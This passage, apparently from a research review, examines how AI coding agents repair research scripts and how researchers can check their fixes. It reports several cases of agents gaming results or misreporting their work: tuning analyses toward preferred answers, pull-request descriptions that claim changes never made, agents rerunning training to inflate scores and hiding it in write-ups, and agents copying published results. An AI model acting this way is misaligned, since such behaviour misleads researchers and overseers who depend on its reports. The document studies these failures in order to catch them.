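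Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. In 11 of its 20 plans with the neutral prompt, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. With the instruction, it did so in 8 plans. Without a rule, it could call the same mixed results supportive.

The paper's counts suggest that the drop in plans with a rule is a small part of the explanation. With the neutral prompt, 2 of the 9 runs without a rule found support, and none of the 11 with a rule did. If the instruction had only made rules rarer, the 12 runs without a rule would have produced about 3 verdicts of support (12 × 2/9). There were 18, and at least 6 of them came from the 8 runs whose plans did contain a rule. The reports changed more than the plans. Of the neutral reports, 10 quoted a rule from their plan, but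 only 2 of the others did, so in many runs with the instruction the model apparently wrote a rule and then ignored it. In one run it settled on a looser rule after seeing its estimates, and in another it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support.

### When a belief did change the estimates

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used the same immigration question and got a different answer. They gave some agents a short paragraph of pro-immigration beliefs and others the opposite, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. The average effects reported by the two groups differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views.

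Even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents' results.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared two opposing beliefs instead of one belief and none. The most likely explanation is how the agents worked. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 as its answer. The two groups were almost identical after the first round but drifted apart in later rounds, and the final choice widened the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write their plan before running anything, were told not to tune their results, and reported all their estimates, which the researchers then averaged.

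The logs show how the drift happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent noted that the estimates were consistently negative. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimates, and switched to a model that adjusts for those differences. The adjustment is a reasonable one, but an agent whose beliefs matched the first estimate had no reason to try it.

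A repair loop is more like Miao and colleagues' design than a plan fixed in advance. The agent sees a result after every change, continues if it rejects that result, and returns one final version. If it rejects results because they differ from the published number, the loop will tend to stop at the first change that produces that number. For the incomes with the corrected data, that change would be dropping the refusal.

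Reading the finished analysis wouldn't reliably expose this. Miao and colleagues' agents submitted 160 analyses across four research questions, and an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of them. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of these, at least two of three reviewers agreed that there was no major error. The human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 others.

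Asking a model to be harsh instead can also lead to errors. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of invented study results, with no code to run, and asked it to interpret them under four different instructions. When the summary showed a real effect and the model was told to look only for weaknesses, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. With a neutral instruction, none did. A second language model judged the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is large. A researcher who tells a model that a result must be wrong may get a "repair" of code that was already correct, much as the blind repair loops damaged correct programs.

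To tell whether an agent repaired a calculation or changed the code until its output matched the published result, a reader needs to know which changes the agent tried, what each one printed and why it stopped. The finished script doesn't contain that history. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that 83% of the systems it covers come with their code, but only 38% come with the random seeds and execution records that would let an outsider check where a number came from.

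## Model explanations and the judgement of researchers

A model that repairs a script usually explains what went wrong and what it changed. It generates the explanation in the same way as the code, so the explanation may not give the real cause of the error or a good reason for the change. In the example of the script that crashed on the word "refused", a model that drops the refusal might explain that a text entry in the income column stopped the calculation, and that it removed the invalid entry so that the average would be correct. This describes the crash and the edit accurately, but the average is wrong because the authors filled in the median instead. A researcher who compares the explanation with the code will not see this error, because the two agree.

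### How often explanations name the real cause

Older models often failed to name the cause of a bug. In *AutoEmpirical* (2025), the best model, a version of Gemini, picked the right cause from a list for 49% of bugs, though it worked from users' bug reports, which lacked detailed code. GPT-4o was very good at identifying symptoms, but someone with a broken script usually knows those already.

Newer models do far better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, check Python and Java programs against written requirements. When a model correctly rejected a program with a planted bug, it also had to explain and fix the bug. Other models judged the explanations and found that 99.5% identified the planted bug. The fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and 85.1% where the tests were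 strictest. The judges seem reliable, since they correctly separated 30 genuine explanations from 30 that Farrag had rewritten to blame a harmless line.

In one case, Claude Haiku reviewed a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 35 and 21, the function called itself with 14 and 21, and would have repeated that call forever. Haiku's explanation traced these calls, so a developer could check every step, and its fix returned the correct answer, 7.

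These programs are short, and each came with a statement of what it should do, which most research scripts lack. The collections are also old and public, so the models' training data may include the correct versions.

The models also explained bugs that didn't exist. They rejected 5.9% of the correct programs when they had to explain and fix, compared with 3.7% when they only gave a verdict. If a researcher submits 100 programs and 10 have a bug, then at these rates the models catch about 9.9 of the bugs and reject 90 × 0.059 = 5.3 correct programs. About a third of the explanations (5.3 of 15.2) then describe a fault that isn't there. If half of the programs had a bug, the share would be about 6%. An explanation is much more trustworthy when there is independent evidence that something is broken, such as a crash, than when a researcher asks a model to look for bugs in a script that seems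 fine. Some of the "fixes" for correct programs broke them.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested older models such as GPT-4o and found that they rejected 60.7% of correct programs on average when asked to explain and fix the code. Scored the same way, Farrag's models rejected 20.3%. Many of these rejections came from errors in the benchmark, including 79 programs that had passed a first audit but had real defects. After corrections, the rate was 5.9%.

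A poor explanation may also make the next repair less likely to succeed. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had three models explain 12 real bugs from 93 combinations of evidence. They scored each explanation on six yes-or-no criteria, then asked the model to fix the bug with and without the explanation. Repairs succeeded more often with higher-scoring explanations. With some groups of low-scoring explanations, they succeeded less often than with no explanation.

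That comparison may be confounded by the difficulty of the bug, since a hard bug probably gets both a poor explanation and a failed repair. Three of the criteria measure only whether the text is readable, brief and refers to specific parts of the code, so a wrong explanation can meet them. Still, the practical finding is sensible. Explanations were best when the model was given the code and the failing test, and large amounts of additional material made them vaguer.

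### Descriptions that leave out or invent changes

Coding agents submit changes to shared software as pull requests, each with a written description of the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The description clearly didn't match the change in 1.7% of all pull requests and 2.1% of bug fixes. The overall rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions and found that the most common fault, in 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made.

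Project maintainers accepted 17.7% of the bug fixes whose descriptions didn't match the code changes, and 73.6% of the other bug fixes. Maintainers may have noticed the mismatch, but some of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the change isn't empty.

The 1.7% is a rough figure from a formula that compares a description's length with the size of the change, the file types it mentions with the files changed, and its wording with the type of task. The formula caught 55% of the mismatches that people found when they checked 600 pull requests by hand. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions generally match their edits. But neither method would detect a description that is accurate about the edit but wrong about why it was needed, like the one for the survey incomes.

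A description can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Neither came close to a recent human method they hadn't seen. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

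The final write-ups gave little or no sign of this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". These agents were doing research rather than repairing scripts, but a repair summary can mislead in the same way. For example, "Converted the county codes so that the tables join" would be a true description of the repair that silently drops seven states.

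### Whether a wrong explanation makes people accept a wrong fix

Nobody seems to have directly tested how model explanations affect researchers' judgement by showing them the same wrong fix with and without a convincing explanation. The most closely related studies give mixed evidence.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted a reviewing tool more when its explanations were longer. But they followed its recommendations most often when the explanations were of moderate length, and rejected more of them when the explanations were longest. The experiment didn't vary whether the recommendations were right, so it can't show whether longer explanations helped people spot bad ones.

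*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included wrong suggestions, though not in a coding task. Among people who first chose the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation, 32.3% of those with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer, compared with 40.2% of those without. These figures combine all the types of explanation in the study, so they don't show how many people would have switched without an explanation.

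Even an accurate explanation may not be enough for readers to spot a flawed analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain descriptions of eight data analyses by Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers had corrected the descriptions where necessary to match the code, but every analysis had at least one flaw. Each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best participants earned a bonus. No flaw was caught by everyone, and some serious ones were missed by everyone.

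One analysis was supposed to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine people noticed when the description was divided into steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternatives. Participants were better at spotting something wrong in the description than something missing from it. Researchers would presumably do better than marketing staff, but they face the same difficulty when a repair drops part of the sample and the explanation doesn't mention it.

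Repeated wrong explanations can also waste a lot of time. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software student described a database request that failed because a time was in the wrong format. One model kept giving explanations and fixes that were "wrong every time", but a different model found the cause immediately. The student could see that the request was still failing, but if the error had been silent, there would have been no such sign that the first explanation was wrong.

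Some reviewers are sceptical of fixes written by language models. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 101 people, mostly academics, reviewed fixes for security flaws. In their comments, 21 expressed more trust in human authors or a preference for them, and 6 expressed distrust of language models. But trusting one kind of author more than another doesn't help a reviewer tell which fix is wrong.

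### A randomised trial with 288 researchers

The best experiment on how ChatGPT affects researchers' checking of scientific code appeared in the journal *PNAS*. Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran seven one-day events in 2024. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams that worked in one of three ways:

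- **Human-only (33 teams):** no AI tools.
- **AI-assisted (35 teams):** ChatGPT, used however the team liked.
- **AI-led (35 teams):** everything through ChatGPT. Members weren't allowed to read the article, the data or the code themselves, though they could correct file paths.

Each team received a published social science article with its code and data, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers already knew of errors in the code of some articles. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

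| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with and without ChatGPT reproduced the results about equally often and equally fast, but the teams without it found more than twice as many major errors (p = 0.006 after adjusting for differences between teams and events). The teams with ChatGPT fell short mainly in finding errors in the regressions and in copied numbers, although neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The two groups were equally good at finding errors in data preparation.

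The number of false alarms, meaning reported errors that weren't errors, didn't differ detectably between the groups, but the estimates are imprecise. AI-led teams raised 0.22 more false alarms than human-only teams, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 fewer to 1.16 more, which is wide given that the average over all teams was 0.68. Because the AI-led teams found so few real errors, a larger share of what they reported was probably false.

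None of the groups was good at finding errors. On average, teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers knew about.

The trial is strong evidence about its own conditions, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose to work without ChatGPT. How far it applies to today's repairs is less clear:

- **Old models:** the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. By comparison with the 37% for AI-led teams, Claude Code got 93.4% of its tasks right in 2026 on a different set of social science packages.
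- **Easy repairs:** the organisers had already reproduced every result with minimal changes, such as new file paths. Since 94% of teams managed this without help, ChatGPT had little room to improve on them.
- **Separate tasks:** teams didn't have to fix the coding errors to reproduce the results. The trial therefore measures how well people find errors in published code, and not whether they accept a model's wrong repair.
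- **Effort:** every participant became a co-author regardless of how well the team did, so some may not have tried very hard. The organisers suggest that teams with ChatGPT may have left part of the responsibility to it.

The last point could explain the missing major errors, but it doesn't fit the finding that, among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors. That difference was not statistically significant, and the teams that sent more prompts may have been more thorough.

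In focus groups in 2025, people from AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept the larger decisions for themselves. Those from AI-led teams described invented file paths and long debugging loops. They already knew the trial's main results, which may have influenced their accounts.

### How researchers check a model's code

Researchers most often check the code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of people at US universities. Each respondent described one recent task in which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable.

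| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
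| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

People most often mentioned running the code as their only check when they were debugging. They did so in 31 of 88 debugging accounts (35%), compared with 21% for data handling, 13% for statistical analysis and 12% for mathematical and scientific computing. This makes some sense, because a crash gives the researcher an obvious goal: making the crash go away. But the code would run without crashing after any of the three repairs to the survey incomes.

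O'Brien and colleagues can't tell from the accounts whether people were fixing harmless typing errors or changing things until the error message disappeared. Running the code is a reasonable way to check a fix for a typing error. Some respondents also read the suggested fix line by line or looked it up in a forum. One used ChatGPT to find an error in about 2,000 lines of code behind a paper under review. That respondent already knew what was wrong with the paper's results and described it to the model, so both could check the answer against that description.

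People sometimes check less as the work goes on. One respondent admitted that the longer and more complicated a script became, "the less I read it". Drawing on earlier interviews, O'Brien (2025) warned in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* that generated code could influence the parameters of an analysis without the scientist knowing. Someone who only runs the code would have no way to notice this.

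Testing habits from other programming didn't seem to carry over. 28.7% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, but only 2.8% of the accounts mentioned automated tests. The accounts are brief and cover one episode each, so people probably did some checks they didn't write down.

Respondents rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output from 1 to 5, and this rating had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). More experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations but didn't report more checks. People with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves. Respondents were somewhat less confident when debugging (3.86, compared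 with 4.19 for other tasks), which suggests that they recognised some of the risk.

Most respondents in 2025 used a chatbot and ran its code themselves. A coding agent normally runs the repaired script before it reports back, so a researcher who reruns it and sees no error learns very little new.

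## Checks that catch wrong fixes

Running a repaired script catches only the fixes that crash. Any stronger check needs some information about the right answer, and the five checks in the table differ mainly in what information they use.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a stored output | A result from before the script broke | Any change in that result | Mistakes that were already in the old script |
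| Work a small case by hand | A written method | Departures from the method | Faults that the small case doesn't trigger |
| Test a relation between outputs | A rule for how the output should change with the input | Faults that break the rule | Faults that keep it |
| Write a second implementation | A description complete enough to start from | Mistakes in only one version | Mistakes in both versions |
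| Review the changed lines | Someone who knows the intended analysis | Changes of method | Faults in other lines or in the data |

### Stored outputs and cases worked by hand

If the researcher still has the average of 47 that the income script printed before it broke, only the median repair reproduces it. Comparing a repair's output with a stored one is a good check because it reveals a changed result whatever the cause. As with a published result, though, the comparison can mislead, because the data may have changed, the old script may have been wrong, or a wrong method may produce the right number.

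If a package update broke the script, a researcher may still be able to produce the missing output by running the script with the old version in a separate environment. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of the wrong repairs that models make after such updates, treats the old behaviour as a possible test oracle. The new version's release notes also help identify the inputs most worth comparing.

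If there is no stored output, the researcher can work through a small case by hand, following the methods section. For the five incomes, the answer is 47, which rules out the repairs that print 50 and 40. For a survey of 5,000 people, five invented rows would be enough, but one of them has to be a refusal, because all three repairs return 50 when given only the four known incomes.

The person who checks the repair should do this calculation, because a model may repeat its own mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 agent-written programs that had failed an independent set of checks. The programs were for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent's reference calculation contained the same error or untested assumption as the program. Other agents' tests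 left out important shapes or loads, or relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have. One program passed all its agent's tests but failed all six independent checks.

Tests written by models have a similar weakness in ordinary software. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such tests on 619 repair tasks, using 82,579 patches from coding agents. The best setup produced tests that failed on the broken code and passed on the reference fix for 59% of the tasks. The tests also accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones for only 9% of the tasks. A repair may therefore be wrong even when an agent reports that its new test failed before the repair and passes now.

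### Relations between outputs

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect, so it doesn't require the right answer. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) presents this as a way to test scientific software that has no known correct output. The table shows four such tests on the income script.

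| Change to the data | Expected average | Drop the refusal | Count it as 0 | Fill in the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 50 | 40 | 47 |
| Shuffle the rows | Unchanged | 50 | 40 | 47 |
| Multiply every income by 10 | 10 times as high | 500 | 400 | 470 |
| Add 10 to every income | 10 higher | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| Add a second refusal | Unchanged | 50 | 33.3 | 45 |

All three repairs pass the shuffling and multiplication tests, so neither test reveals the fault. These tests would catch other faults, such as a dependence on row order or a cutoff in the wrong unit. Adding 10 to every income exposes one of the wrong repairs, because the zero stays at zero and the average rises by 8 instead of 10.

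The last test can mislead. The method in the paper fills in the median for a refusal, so one more refusal can change the average income, and here the result is 45. A researcher who trusted the reasonable-sounding rule that the average shouldn't change would reject the correct repair and keep the one that drops the refusal.

The main difficulty is therefore finding rules that are true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess their rules or extract them from existing material, so the rules may be wrong. Optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, are an exception because many of their rules can be proved mathematically. For example, removing a restriction can never make the best schedule more expensive. Even for these problems, such tests provably cannot detect some errors.

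Models can propose rules too. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read 100 popular Python packages, infer rules that the code should obey and search for inputs that broke them. When people reviewed its bug reports, 56% described real bugs. Among the 21 reports ranked highest by the team's scoring system, 86% did. The agent found faults in mature packages, including NumPy, the main Python library for numerical computing. But a researcher who let an agent fix every reported violation would change a good deal of correct code.

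Checks based on how a system should behave can catch errors that running the code can't. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built 243 simulations of factories, and 30 contained silent errors. Building and running the simulations exposed none of the 30, while eight behavioural checks exposed 16. In half of the 30, the agent stopped two machines during an operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the simulation counted the break as work and showed the operator busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. The behavioural checks didn't catch errors that came from misreading the specification. Yan and colleagues' RADAR, whose runtime checks reduce silent errors in data analysis, has much the same limit.

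### A second implementation

A researcher can also have someone write the analysis again from its description and compare the results. In the factory study, the agents' independent versions gave different results from a published model built by experts, which exposed an error in that model.

The check depends on the two versions making different mistakes. Engineers have doubted this assumption since 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that many versions failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test, and the team ran each on a million random inputs.

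Although 27 of the 48 programs never failed, the others tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Each program had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, and the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5.

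Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But the published counts are consistent with a group of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. If that group exists, a researcher who has one of the 18 and picks another program at random from the remaining 47 has a 17 in 47 chance (36%) of getting two that agree on the same wrong answers.

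Checking a fix with a different model helps. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve mostly older models on 224 programming contest problems. Taking the majority of five programs gave 44% of the improvement that would be possible if their errors were independent, but 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, using multiple-choice questions, that two models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when both are accurate.

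A second implementation also needs a complete description. Someone given only the five incomes and a request for the average will probably drop the refusal and get the same result as the wrong repair.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its paper

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tested how well an agent could reproduce a paper's results from its data and a description of its methods. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. For each paper, one language model extracted the methods without any results, and another copied the results tables with the numbers blanked out. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. Software compared each cell with the published value.

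The team tested seven combinations of model and agent program. The regression coefficients had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, more than 80% of the coefficients also fell within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. These rates leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to find, so it got the right sign for about 78% of the full set.

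A language model compared the agents' code with the original code to find the causes of the mismatches. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their own code incompletely or incorrectly, and the next largest to agents' mistakes. In one paper, the data recorded the Democrats as party 200, but the text didn't mention this. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a different result, while GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. Exact shares would be unreliable, because people who checked 49 of the model's explanations confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10.

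Some mismatches weren't errors. Many of the largest seemed to arise because the papers reported dollars while the data were in cents. The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues reran the same agent on 20 of the papers, 25% to 32% of the coefficients changed by more than 1.96 original standard errors. So if a rebuilt analysis doesn't match a repaired script, the script may still be right, and the researcher has to find out why they differ.

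Holtdirk and colleagues had models reanalyse published claims with new code and found the same gap between broad and exact agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies but matched the effect size in 24%. GPT-5.5 matched the effect size in 34% and GLM-5.1, an openly available model, in 31%. Removing the methods section from the paper left Opus at 24%, which suggests that it wasn't following the published method closely. In the 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, Opus matched the effect size in 40% and the people, who could choose their own methods, in 28%. Such a reanalysis can help detect that a repaired script has reversed a conclusion, but it is too imprecise to show that the script returns 50 instead of 47.

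### Reviewing the changed lines

An expert who compares the old and new versions of the income script will see a line that removes the refusal, and can quickly reject it by checking the methods section. Review works best on changes like this, which are visible and contradict something in writing. It works less well when a change's effect depends on the data. A line that turns numeric county codes into text looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers that some codes begin with zero, so the reviewer should also see the row counts before and after the join.

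Experts miss errors and disagree, as the researchers in the *PNAS* trial and the developers who judged patches in 2019 did. Several teams have therefore built detectors, programs that predict whether a patch that passes the tests is correct. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on Java bugs. One crashed on more than half of the patches from older repair tools. The table shows the error rates of three others on patches from ten older tools and from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model.

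| Detector | Correct patches rejected, older tools | Wrong patches accepted, older tools | Correct patches rejected, RepairLLaMA | Wrong patches accepted, RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect (asks a language model) | 55% | 13% | 63% | 23% |
| Invalidator (runs the patched program on extra tests) | 8% | 65% | 11% | 88% |
| Yang and colleagues' tool (judges how natural the code looks) | 46% | 51% | 21% | 77% |

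The detector that judges how natural the code looks accepted far more wrong patches from RepairLLaMA than from the older tools. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because language models write natural-looking code whether or not it is correct.

Of the 170 RepairLLaMA patches, 63 (37%) were correct. Among those that LLM4PatchCorrect approved, 49% were correct, so an approved patch was still about as likely to be wrong as right. Among those that Invalidator approved, only 38% were correct. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many wrong patches a check catches together with how many correct ones it keeps, how many it leaves undecided and what it costs. LLM4PatchCorrect would look good on detection rate alone, but that rate doesn't show how many correct patches it rejected.

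Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reads the patches in random order. If K of N patches are correct and the developer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one correct patch is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three patches, one of them correct, reading two gives a chance of 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Random reading beat the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. There are usually only a few patches per bug, so a detector can't save much reading. The comparison assumes that the developer recognises a correct patch on sight, which is optimistic for research code.

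### Locking the plan and recomputing the numbers

One way to catch a wrong fix while the agent is working is to write down the analysis plan before the repair and forbid changes to it. For the income survey, the plan would state that the average covers five people and that the median replaces missing incomes. A repair that averages four people would then visibly violate the plan.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for brain imaging studies. A model turns a question into a plan that fixes the outcome, the groups, the datasets, the variables to adjust for and the success criteria. The software locks the plan with a hash, a value computed from the file's contents that changes if anybody edits the file. Ordinary code runs the analysis, and five fixed rules decide whether the result may go into a report. One rule rejects a comparison if, for example, the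 patients and the healthy people were scanned on different machines and the analysis doesn't adjust for that difference. If a claim fails, the model may propose a new analysis, but the software rejects any proposal that changes the question or the datasets or drops an adjustment. A similar restriction would suit a repair agent.

In a test on 150 deliberately flawed claims, CONFIRM accepted at most 3%, while four other methods, including a language model acting as judge, accepted 23% to 38%. The strictest version of CONFIRM accepted none of them, but it withheld 59% of the claims that the published literature supports. Most of the withheld claims had failed to replicate in a second dataset, so withholding some of them may have been right.

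The comparison favours CONFIRM because the flaws closely match the rules it applies. All the methods judged results from the same locked plans, so the experiment shows the benefit of fixed rules over a model's judgement but not how much the lock itself helps.

Even with a locked plan, the numbers in the text may be out of date after a repair. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), agents attached a recipe to each number they wrote in a paper. A recipe is a few lines of Python that recompute the number from the raw data. On a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed, two models working separately agreed that 13 were wrong. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of them, while searching the project's files for a matching value caught 1. The recipes also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers.

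Running the check automatically made a large difference. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, up to six in each, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the drafts. An average of 3.08 errors per paper remained without a check, and 2.96 remained when the agent was told it could run the check itself. When software ran the check after every edit and reported the mismatches, no errors remained, even when the agent had instructions not to weaken the paper's main results. Software should therefore also run a repair agent's checks automatically.

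Recomputing a number can confirm that the code produces it, but not that the code implements the method. One recipe for recomputing a number counted 14 data series where the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones, and it still passed. If the repaired income script drops the refusal and the paper reports 50, the recipe will also return 50, whether or not the method allows dropping the refusal.

### Hiding the answer and keeping a history

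Stored outputs are most useful when the agent can't see them during the repair, because it may copy them. SWE-bench Science similarly keeps its private tests in a separate container. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The team then blanked the tables and told the agents to stay in their own folder. Afterwards, software searched the logs for forbidden files and the scripts for results typed in by hand. The original papers were still on the same machine, so removing them would have been safer. A researcher can hide the stored outputs by giving the agent the methods section without the results, then compare the numbers after the repair.

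Small, separate changes are easier to review, since an expert can judge a three-line edit faster than a rewritten script. But they don't necessarily make the repair more accurate. When small models repaired programs repeatedly without tests, single replacements did more damage than complete rewrites.

A history of the repair should record each change separately, with the script's output before and after. For the incomes, the entry would show that the script crashed, that the agent removed a row and that the average became 50. Dunn and colleagues warn that a researcher can keep prompting until a preferred result appears and then publish only the final code, which will rerun perfectly. A history that includes the discarded attempts would expose this. Dunn and colleagues also advise treating the commands the model ran and the files it produced as a record of what happened, and its written reasons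 as claims about its own process. Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong repairs such a history prevents, but keeping one takes little effort, and the other checks are easier to apply when a researcher can return to the version before each change.
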